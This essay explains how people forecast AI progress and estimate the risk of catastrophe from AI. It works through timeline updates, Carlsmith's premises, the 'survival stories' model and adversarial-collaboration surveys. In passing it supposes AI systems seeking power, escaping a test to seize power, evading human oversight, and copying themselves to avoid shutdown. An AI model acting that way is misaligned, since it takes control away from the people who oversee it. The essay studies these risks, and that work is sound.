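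### Turning a trend into a forecast

A forecaster who trusts the trend still has to decide what length of task would be enough. The AI Futures Project's structural model originally used time horizons to forecast an "automated coder", which exists once the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say this method has "huge weaknesses". One is that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder. Another is that people disagree about whether the doublings will keep getting faster.

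These judgments can move the forecast a long way. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was new data. Another was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, so he lowered the time horizon he thought necessary, at 80 percent success, from three years to one. That threefold reduction is 1.6 doublings, so at his assumed doubling time of four months, this judgment alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

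The group has since added a method that doesn't use time horizons. It estimates how many times as fast AI makes software engineers, subtracts one, and assumes the remainder doubles at regular intervals. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5, and three doublings would make them 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast. Speed-up is closer to what people care about, but the method relies on engineers' estimates of their own speed-up, which may be too high.

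In November the group changed its forecast again because of a METR study of Anthropic. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had put the chance of this at under 4 percent. They reran the model, kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, and got a median of February 2027 for AI that could replace human AI researchers. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

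The new forecast depends on an estimate of the speed-up, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3-fold or as high as threefold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check how METR weighed them. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the study as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion afterward, because a shortage of computing power could still slow progress.

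### Forecasts made in November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind that month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, partly because of what AI's progress in fields with checkable answers implies for AI research. Paul Christiano, who in 2014 saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless change was rapid, now thinks very rapid change is a real possibility. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of his view.

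Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. He debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast on November 27, and Patel (2026) reports both men's estimates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The forecasts below are for several different milestones.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 |
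| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
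| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The dates given by Erdil and the AI Futures Project are 13 years apart, but they are for different achievements. Replacing AI researchers is much narrower than full automation, and a person could consistently expect the first in 2027 and the second in 2040. The fairest comparison is on the one event to which Erdil and Kokotajlo both gave a probability. Erdil put it at about 20 percent and Kokotajlo at above 50 percent. Erdil says they differ mainly because he is less confident that AI could keep accelerating its own progress on a fixed stock of chips.

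Some of these forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and so does Christiano. A ban would therefore not refute them, just as it would not refute Chalmers' conclusion.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That is a view about policy, which someone could hold with almost any timeline. An earlier survey, from December 2024, covered more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences, and one of its forecasts is already out of date.

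### How earlier forecasts turned out

That forecast concerned mathematics. Todd reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI solved one of those problems, Navier-Stokes, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. The median forecast was about 28 years too late, although mathematics is the field in which AI has surprised people most. This error is a good reason not to rely on a researcher survey alone to predict when a dangerous capability will arrive.

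Todd also compared outcomes with forecasts from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events. Most forecasters expected AI to reach a time horizon of three hours at 80 percent success by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd, who is on the panel, predicted that AI would score 23 percent on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2026, well above any group's average. AI scored 53 percent a year early.

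Overall, Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that someone would have done well by assuming that whatever these leaders predicted for six months ahead would take six to 18 months.

Forecasters' past underestimates of AI progress do not show that they will underestimate it next time. The errors probably had a common cause, because AI progress sped up in 2024 and many people expected it to return partway to the older, slower trend. That makes them closer to one mistake than to several. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output, so they misjudged AI's capabilities much more than its economic effects.

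The AI Futures Project's best-known forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), erred in the other direction. It described month by month how AI might become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress during 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. With more data, they raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026.

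Their results varied a lot by measure. In the scenario, AI's best score on a software benchmark rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5 percent, so the gain was about a fifth of what they had predicted. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, more than the $18 billion they had predicted. The overall figure also depends on how they combine the measures. Averaging over categories gives roughly 60 to 65 percent, while averaging over individual predictions gives 75 percent.

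A slower pace delays the scenario but does not rule it out. The scenario appeared in April 2025 and placed the climb from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, about 21 to 33 months later. At 65 percent of that pace, the climb would come after 32 to 51 months, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly. Progress at 65 percent of the predicted pace is a fairly good record so far for such an aggressive forecast. But Lifland and Kokotajlo mostly graded predictions about ordinary progress, and the scenario's most dramatic claims are about what happens after AI takes over the research.

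A forecaster can also overreact to a surprise. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Seven weeks later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, more than double the previous record. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative. But METR had so few tasks hard enough to test the model that the estimate's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November the longest time horizon was 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but her original median looks close.

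### Common mistakes with dates

Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which means he thinks it is as likely to come before then as after. People often quote a median as if it were a predicted date, but this one doesn't imply that he considers the 2030s safe. He also gives about a one in five chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, which a government would miss if it recorded only his median.

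The most likely year can differ from the median, and it can still be unlikely. Suppose that in 2025 a forecaster gives strong AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 15 percent in 2027, 12 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 8 percent in 2030, with the other 45 percent spread over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and the forecaster thinks there is an 85 percent chance that strong AGI will not arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

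Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence when they rely on the same source. Lifland and colleagues, Patel, and Davidson all cite METR's study of Anthropic. If METR misread the redacted evidence, all three would have to revise their forecasts in the same direction.

When an early date passes, the probability that the event will never happen may rise only slightly, though skeptics may conclude that it never will. Suppose someone gives strong AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a 50 percent chance of arriving later and a 10 percent chance of never arriving. If it hasn't arrived by 2028, "never" makes up 10 of the remaining 60 percentage points, so its probability has risen from 10 percent to about 17 percent.

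The miss would still count heavily against someone who had been nearly certain. A forecaster who gave 95 percent to arrival by the end of 2027 gave the miss only a 5 percent chance, while the one who gave 40 percent gave it a 60 percent chance. The miss is therefore 12 times as likely under the second forecast, which is a strong reason to favor the second forecaster over the first.

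## Carrying uncertainty about capability through to the risk estimate

Erdil and Kokotajlo gave very different probabilities for the same intelligence explosion, and nobody can yet show which of them is right. A risk estimate can include that kind of doubt, because the unconditional risk is a sum over all the capability outcomes that might occur:

unconditional risk = the sum of (probability of each outcome × conditional risk given that outcome)

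The outcomes must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility. An earlier example had someone who put the risk of society losing control at 30 percent if AI becomes superintelligent and 10 percent if it stays at human level. If this person also allows for a plateau below human level, with a risk of 1 percent, the calculation might look like this:

| Outcome | Probability | Conditional risk | Contribution |
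|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau below human level | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Human level and no further | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Superintelligence | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Total | 100% | | 18.2% |

Now suppose the person will say only that the probability of superintelligence is somewhere between 20 and 80 percent, and splits the remaining probability between the other two outcomes in the same proportion as before. The total risk is then between about 11 and 25 percent. Even someone who refuses to give any probabilities for capability can conclude that the risk is between 1 and 30 percent, because a weighted average can't fall outside the range of the numbers it averages.

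In some arguments, only one outcome, such as superintelligence, is dangerous. The risk is then proportional to the probability of that outcome, so halving the probability halves the risk.

Uncertainty about how capable AI will become therefore widens or scales the risk estimate, but an estimate is still possible. Uncertainty about how likely loss of control would be at a given level of capability is a bigger problem. Someone who thinks the risk from superintelligence could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent would learn little about loss of control from a perfect forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

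*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) argues that doubt about a premise concerning AI goals lowers the probability of catastrophe but not to zero, so the conclusion that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk still stands. This is correct but proves little, since one in a billion is also more than zero. The importance of the risk depends on how far the probability falls.

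### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, estimate the risk from a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. The three philosophers describe four ways this could happen, which they call survival stories:

1. Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
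2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
4. Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity.

They estimate the chance that each story succeeds if the ones before it have failed. Multiplying the four chances of failure gives the probability of destruction. They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads.

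Their time frame is a few thousand years, and "destroy" covers extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It leaves out a world in which AI systems hold political power but let people run their private lives. That would still be loss of control at the scale of all society, so the figures below are not estimates of loss of control. They describe five imaginary people:

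| Chance of success | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| AI destroys humanity | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each story, so across the four stories their estimates of the risk of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply that factor to survival, where the optimist's 99.99 percent is only about three times the pessimist's 34 percent. The method also works with ranges. Someone who gives each story a 5 to 25 percent chance gets a risk of 32 to 81 percent. The paper puts the lower end at 24 percent, but 0.75⁴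 is about 0.32.

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's view is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5 percent. Suppose the two kinds of plateau together have an 80 percent chance of saving humanity. Extremely powerful AI then has a 20 percent chance of arriving, and an optimist who puts the total risk under 5 percent has to believe that alignment or oversight has more than a 75 percent chance of working. That may not seem too high to someone who trusts AI developers.

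The strong optimist's 0.01 percent is also open to a more general objection. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that an expert's figure is the probability of disaster if the expert's argument is sound. If the argument is more likely to be flawed than the disaster is to happen, the figure is suspect. Suppose the optimist accepts a 5 percent chance that the four-story model is badly wrong, and would put the risk at 10 percent in that case. The summation rule gives 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.5 percent, 50 times the original figure.

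### Changing one estimate at a time

The alignment fan gives technical plateau only a 10 percent chance, so this person considers it 90 percent likely that AI could become extremely powerful. Raising technical plateau to 90 percent and leaving everything else alone cuts the risk from 21.6 to 2.4 percent:

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.024

It is tempting to conclude that capability is what matters most. But the other three stories can have similar effects:

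| Story changed | Original chance | Risk if the chance is 0% | Risk if the chance is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 24% | 2.4% |
| Cultural plateau | 20% | 27% | 2.7% |
| Alignment | 50% | 43.2% | 4.3% |
| Oversight | 40% | 36% | 3.6% |

Technical plateau produces the lowest number because its chance started lowest and could rise the most. It also has the narrowest range of the four, 21.6 percentage points, compared with almost 39 for alignment. If the alignment fan learned for certain that no scientific barrier existed, their risk estimate would rise only from 21.6 to 24 percent.

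Halving any of the four chances of failure halves the risk, so a premise's importance depends on how far evidence could reasonably move its estimate. A 90 percent chance of a technical plateau is hard to defend over thousands of years. As Cappelen and colleagues observe, a shortage of training data might slow AI for decades, but it is a weak reason to expect a halt lasting millennia. A high figure is easier to defend over the next ten years, so anyone who changes the time frame has to estimate this chance again.

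The figure for alignment is also open to dispute. In *Defending Alignment*, a published reply to the paper, Svarc argues that conflicting goals do not imply destruction. Countries have conflicting goals, and some seek power, but we don't usually conclude that they will destroy humanity. In *Responses to Critics* (2025), Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries deter one another because they are comparably strong, whereas humanity might be unable to deter a superintelligence. They add that they never said alignment was extremely unlikely, only that nobody should be as confident in it as the strong optimist is. If Svarc persuaded the alignment fan to be that confident, the risk would fall to 4.3 percent without any change in the capability forecast.

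### Carlsmith's estimates

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of the steps toward catastrophe. In 2021 he gave these estimates for his six premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

| Premise, in brief | Probability | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
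| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power with high impact | 65% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 12.8% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |
| All six | 5.1% | |

Proving the capability premise would raise the total from about 5 percent to about 8 percent. Lowering the premise to 10 percent would cut the total to 0.8 percent. As with the alignment fan, new evidence about capability could raise the total by less than it could lower it. Certainty that premise 3 or premise 5 is true would raise the risk much more than certainty that premise 1 is true. Premise 6 does not apply to society-wide loss of control, so the original total for that outcome is 5.4 percent.

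In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Greater confidence that the systems would arrive can't explain the whole increase, because even certainty about premise 1 gives only 7.9 percent. He must also have raised his probability for at least one later premise. Many forecasters now expect very capable AI decades before 2070, but anyone who updates only premise 1 in his original numbers will still get a total below 8 percent.

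In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of MIRI assesses a shorter, three-premise version of the argument that Carlsmith had supplied. He gives the premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. Replacing his 85 percent for the capability premise with Carlsmith's 65 percent would still leave a risk of 59 percent.

### When the steps are correlated

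Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, but the probabilities are hard to choose because whatever makes one step fail may make the next one fail too. Intense competition between AI companies, for example, could speed up research, make a ban harder to agree on and leave less time to test each system.

Suppose someone can't decide between the strong optimist and the pessimist and thinks each is equally likely to be right. Averaging their numbers gives each survival story a 50 percent chance, and multiplying the chances of failure gives a risk of 6.25 percent, the same as the moderate optimist's. But if one of the two is right, the risk is either 0.01 percent or 65.6 percent. Those average 32.8 percent, more than five times the moderate optimist's figure.

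The person went wrong by averaging each story separately before multiplying. The pessimist expected technical plateau to fail and the optimist didn't, so its failure is evidence that the pessimist is right. The chance that cultural plateau also fails should therefore rise from 50 to 82 percent. After two failures the chance for alignment to fail is 89 percent, and after three the chance for oversight is about 90 percent. Multiplying these figures gives the right answer:

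0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 = 0.328

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, finds a more specific link, between alignment and oversight. People would probably use AI to oversee very powerful AI, and this works only if the overseeing AI is itself aligned. If half of the promising ways to oversee AI depend on alignment, then once alignment fails, the chance that oversight works falls from 50 to 25 percent, and the moderate optimist's risk rises from 6.25 to 9.4 percent. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33 percent, but it is 50 percent.) Grossi also divides the methods into three equally likely kinds: those that depend on alignment, those that amount to banning the research, and those that need neither. Only the last kind is left once alignment and the ban have failed, so the chance that oversight works falls to about 17 percent and the risk rises to 10.4 percent.

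Grossi's argument is a good reason to choose a lower number for oversight, and it shows how easily someone can write "50 percent" without imagining the world in which the earlier stories have failed. It doesn't expose an error in Cappelen and colleagues' arithmetic, because Grossi accepts the formula and they had already defined the chance for oversight as conditional on the failure of alignment. Grossi's exact figures depend on treating methods as equally likely when nothing favors one over another, a principle that Grossi acknowledges is controversial.

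### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people who multiply the probabilities of many steps usually end up with a number that is too small. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50 percent chance, for a total of about 2 percent. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74 percent, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

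Yudkowsky identifies three errors. People update too little when they imagine that the earlier stages have already happened, which is the problem of correlation again. They treat a stage as necessary when it can be bypassed. They also prefer to assign each stage a moderate probability, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely. At 80 percent a stage, five stages give 33 percent, ten give 11 percent and twenty give about 1 percent.

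This could easily happen to Carlsmith's argument. If premise 4 were split into deployment, power-seeking and serious damage, each part would need a probability of about 87 percent to keep the premise at 65 percent. A reader who found 65 percent reasonable for each part would lower the premise to 27 percent and the overall risk estimate from 5.1 to 2.2 percent, without having learned anything new about AI.

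Several people who replied to Yudkowsky's post objected to calling the method a fallacy. One commenter pointed out that the name blurs the difference between splitting an event into stages and making mistakes while doing so. Another quoted a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. They seem right that the method itself is not a fallacy, though Yudkowsky is right about the errors people make when using it. Silver's forecast is also only one case, and an unlikely event sometimes happens even when the forecast was good.

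Repeating an estimate with fewer steps is one way to check for the problem. Carlsmith's three-premise version also comes to about 5 percent, which is weak evidence that splitting the argument into six premises did not lower the result, because he may have chosen the shorter version's numbers to match.

The direction of the error depends on which probabilities someone is multiplying. Adding steps to Carlsmith's path toward catastrophe makes catastrophe look less likely, while adding barriers that must all hold for humanity to survive makes survival look less likely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* explains that a long list of alternatives can mislead in the same way. Ten possible routes to disaster with a 5 percent chance each give a total of 50 percent if no two can occur together, and about 40 percent if they are independent. If all ten happen only when the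 same safeguard fails, the total could be as low as 5 percent.

### Many routes to one outcome

Carlsmith's calculation covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true. It leaves out others, such as AI systems escaping from a test before deployment and seizing power. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, another published reply to Cappelen and colleagues, Leonard Dung (2025) concludes that any such argument gives only a lower bound on the risk. Multiplying the probabilities that each survival story fails gives an upper bound instead, because humanity might survive in a way nobody listed.

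Dung suggests using both methods together. If someone's lower bound is above their upper bound, at least one of their estimates must be wrong. For example, Carlsmith's revised figure of over 10 percent would be hard to reconcile with the moderate optimist's 6.25 percent. The comparison is imperfect, because Carlsmith's definition of disempowerment may include worlds that Cappelen and colleagues would count as survival.

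Dung worries that the four stories leave out one in which many superhuman AI systems hold each other in check. If one system tried to take over, the others would stop it, so the systems wouldn't have to share human goals and people wouldn't have to be able to switch them off. Cappelen and colleagues are happy to add this as a fifth story. If the alignment fan gave it a 30 percent chance of coming true when the other four had failed, the fan's estimate of the risk would fall from 21.6 to 15.1 percent.

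They agree that their method gives an upper bound but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons they might stay away, such as illness or a canceled babysitter. The list will rarely miss the real reason. The comparison is not very reassuring, because people know from experience why friends miss parties, and nobody has any experience of superintelligence.

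AI might also cause a disaster even if its capabilities plateau. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2025) compares AI to the financial system, where no single bank has to be powerful enough to cause a crisis. Banks become more fragile together until a shock brings many of them down. Widespread use of fairly limited AI might weaken institutions in the same way. If so, the conditional risk under a technical plateau is not zero. Suppose it is 2 percent and the alignment fan gives technical plateau a 90 percent chance. Plateau worlds then add 1.8 percent to the 2.4 percent from other worlds, so nearly half of the 4.2 percent total comes from worlds in which AI never became extremely powerful in the usual sense.

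Cappelen and colleagues reply that such a world wouldn't count as a technical plateau, because the AI would have been powerful enough to destroy humanity over a long period. This makes the model consistent but makes a technical plateau harder to achieve. A reader who accepts the reply should consider that story less likely than the phrase "scientific barriers" suggests.

It is safer to estimate each route separately within each capability outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that multiplying the same factors, such as capability, autonomy and access, for every kind of disaster hides differences between them. For instance, a rogue agent needs a lot of autonomy, but a terrorist's tool may need very little. Suppose that superintelligence brings a 15 percent chance of an AI takeover and, if no takeover happens, a 10 percent chance that humans gradually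 lose control. The risk given superintelligence is then 15% + 0.85 × 10%, or 23.5 percent, which goes into the summation rule.

### How timing changes conditional risk

The calculations above change the probability of powerful AI but hold the conditional risk fixed, although the arrival date affects both. Soares told Carlsmith that the odds would be much better if AGI came after 2070, and most of the 23 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe in Soares' estimate came from the possibility of having more time than expected.

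In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. On those guesses, the risk would be 42 percent if superintelligence arrived in 2030, 32 percent in 2040 and 12 percent in 2060.

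Consider two people who are both certain that superintelligence will arrive in one of those three years:

| | 2030 | 2040 | 2060 | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional risk | 42% | 32% | 12% | |
| Probabilities with an early timeline | 50% | 30% | 20% | 33% |
| Probabilities with a late timeline | 10% | 30% | 60% | 21% |

They agree that superintelligence is coming and on how dangerous it would be in any given year, but their overall risk estimates differ by 12 percentage points only because they expect it to arrive at different times.

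The straight line is McAleese's rough guess. Progress could slow if researchers solve the easy problems first, or speed up if many more people join the field. McAleese also notes that safety research becomes more relevant as superintelligence approaches, because researchers can experiment on the kind of system that will matter. If so, ten extra years would help more just before superintelligence than at a time when nobody yet knows what it will look like.

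A delay can also make growth faster once it starts. McAleese mentions a hardware overhang, in which powerful chips accumulate before the necessary software exists. Once someone writes that software, it can immediately run on a huge number of them. Suppose the risk is 25 percent with slow growth and 55 percent with fast growth, and fast growth has a 20 percent chance. The total risk is 31 percent. Ten years later, better preparation has cut both risks by 10 points, but an overhang has raised the chance of fast growth to 50 percent. The total is now 30 percent, because the overhang has offset almost all the benefit of the preparation.

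Grossi describes how a failed ban could have a similar result. In this scenario, an accident frightens people into cutting funds for AI research, but powerful AI still arrives, more slowly and mainly through systems improving themselves. Because human researchers have not kept up, their methods for overseeing AI are out of date. So the benefit of a delay depends on whether safety research continues during it.

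This limits what anyone can learn by changing Carlsmith's first premise alone. Someone who moves the expected date from 2060 to 2030 should also reconsider how hard it will be to build safe systems and whether people will correct failures in time. The total could then be well above 7.9 percent.

### Whether the numbers are too arbitrary to use

Critics can fairly question the value of any of these figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe, commonly called "P(doom)", and that each estimate reflects one person's judgment. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability into four components and calls its own inputs "rough numerical guesses".

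Grossi goes further and argues that we probably can't give even a range, because there may be survival stories that nobody has thought of. Adding one unknown story with a 50 percent chance halves the moderate optimist's risk to 3.1 percent, and adding four such stories lowers it to 0.39 percent. Since nobody knows how many there are, Grossi thinks people can only state the risk conditional on some assumption about them.

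Refusing to use numbers also has drawbacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that most work on catastrophic AI risk leaves uncertainty implicit in narratives and scenarios, which makes it hard to use for setting priorities or risk thresholds. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable when people have to choose and doing nothing is one of the choices. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials either, but they had test results and earlier flights of the same shuttle to go on, which is much better evidence than anyone has about superintelligence.

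A model can also be useful when nobody trusts its final number. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a long dispute in California over what to do with old offshore oil platforms. A model turned the discussion toward specific assumptions and objectives, and 20 of the 22 organizations then agreed on a plan. AI risk is harder because it can't be studied as directly as fish and removal costs, but the same approach can show which assumption deserves the most attention.

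Suppose a reader is willing to give only ranges for the four ways in which the survival stories might fail:

| Failure | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technical plateau | 50% | 95% | 1.9 |
| No cultural plateau | 70% | 95% | 1.4 |
| Alignment fails | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| Oversight fails | 40% | 90% | 2.25 |
| AI destroys humanity | 2.8% | 65% | 23 |

The range is too wide to serve as a forecast, but it shows what this reader most needs to find out. The highest possible risk would still be about 12 times the lowest if the reader settled whether a technical plateau will happen, but only about six times the lowest if they settled whether alignment works. Unknown survival stories don't change this comparison if they are unrelated to the four listed, because they reduce the high and low figures by the same proportion. Grossi's objection is therefore a strong reason to distrust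 the 2.8 and 65 percent figures, but a much weaker reason to doubt the ranking of the premises.

The ranking still depends on the ranges. If a reader thinks the chance of AI becoming extremely powerful could be anywhere from 2 to 95 percent, the first row has a ratio of nearly 48, and capability becomes by far the most important thing to investigate.

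## Checking whether capability is what people disagree about

Ranges like these show what one reader most needs to find out, but not why two people disagree. Two people can share the same uncertainty about one premise and disagree because of another, about which each feels confident.

### How to find a crux

Suppose Ruth puts the risk of society losing control at 40 percent, while Omar and Lena each put it at 4 percent. All three think only superintelligence could cause it, so the last column is the product of the other two:

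| | Probability of superintelligence | Conditional risk | Unconditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Omar | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Lena | 80% | 5% | 4% |

Ruth disagrees with Omar and Lena for different reasons, although the gap in the last column is the same. Swapping one number at a time shows this. If Omar took Ruth's 80 percent and kept his own conditional risk, his total would rise from 4 to 32 percent, so he and Ruth disagree mainly about capability. Lena already agrees with Ruth about capability. Proof that superintelligence was coming would raise Lena's estimate to only 5 percent and Ruth's to 50, leaving them further apart than before.

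The swap works only if everyone is answering the same question. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. Someone might be one-sixth confident of rolling a star, counting only the known star, yet say that four of the six sides could produce one. People also have to state their starting point. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that it is very hard to find examples of people doing this in policy debates.

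The next step is to ask which answers would move each person. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, use the example of Alice, who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent. She sees a 35 percent chance that AI will show by 2030 that it tries to copy itself and avoid shutdown, and in that case her estimate would be 28 percent. If it doesn't, her estimate has to be 15.7 percent, because the two must average out to what she believes now:

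0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

The value of a question depends on how far each answer would move her and how likely she thinks that answer is:

value = P(yes) × D(risk if yes, risk now) + P(no) × D(risk if no, risk now)

Here D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. With base-10 logarithms, Alice's question is worth about 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217, so her question would resolve only about 2 percent of her uncertainty. A question about an event that would completely change someone's mind can be worth even less if they think the event almost certainly won't happen.

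### The 2023 experiment

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for such questions in April and May 2023, in a study later published in *Risk Analysis*. They used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify the evidence that would change their minds. They recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 researchers who were concerned about AI risk and either worked on AI safety or had other knowledge of AI. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Opponents met on video calls to summarize each other's views, and the group came up with about 250 possible cruxes.

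The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap well, since each group could summarize the other's best arguments.

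Adversarial collaborations often end without a clear change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in one said that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers.

Both groups also estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. The skeptics' median was 90 percent and the concerned group's was 88 percent. If a catastrophe requires AI of this kind, dividing by these figures gives the conditional risk:

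- Skeptics: 0.12% ÷ 0.90 = 0.13%
- Concerned: 20% ÷ 0.88 = 23%

The concerned group's estimate was about 167 times the skeptics' before the division and about 170 times afterward, so disagreement about this capability premise explains almost none of the gap. The calculation is rough, because the median risk estimate and the median capability estimate may come from different people. But the groups' views on capability are so similar that only a huge distortion would change the conclusion.

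### Human level and beyond

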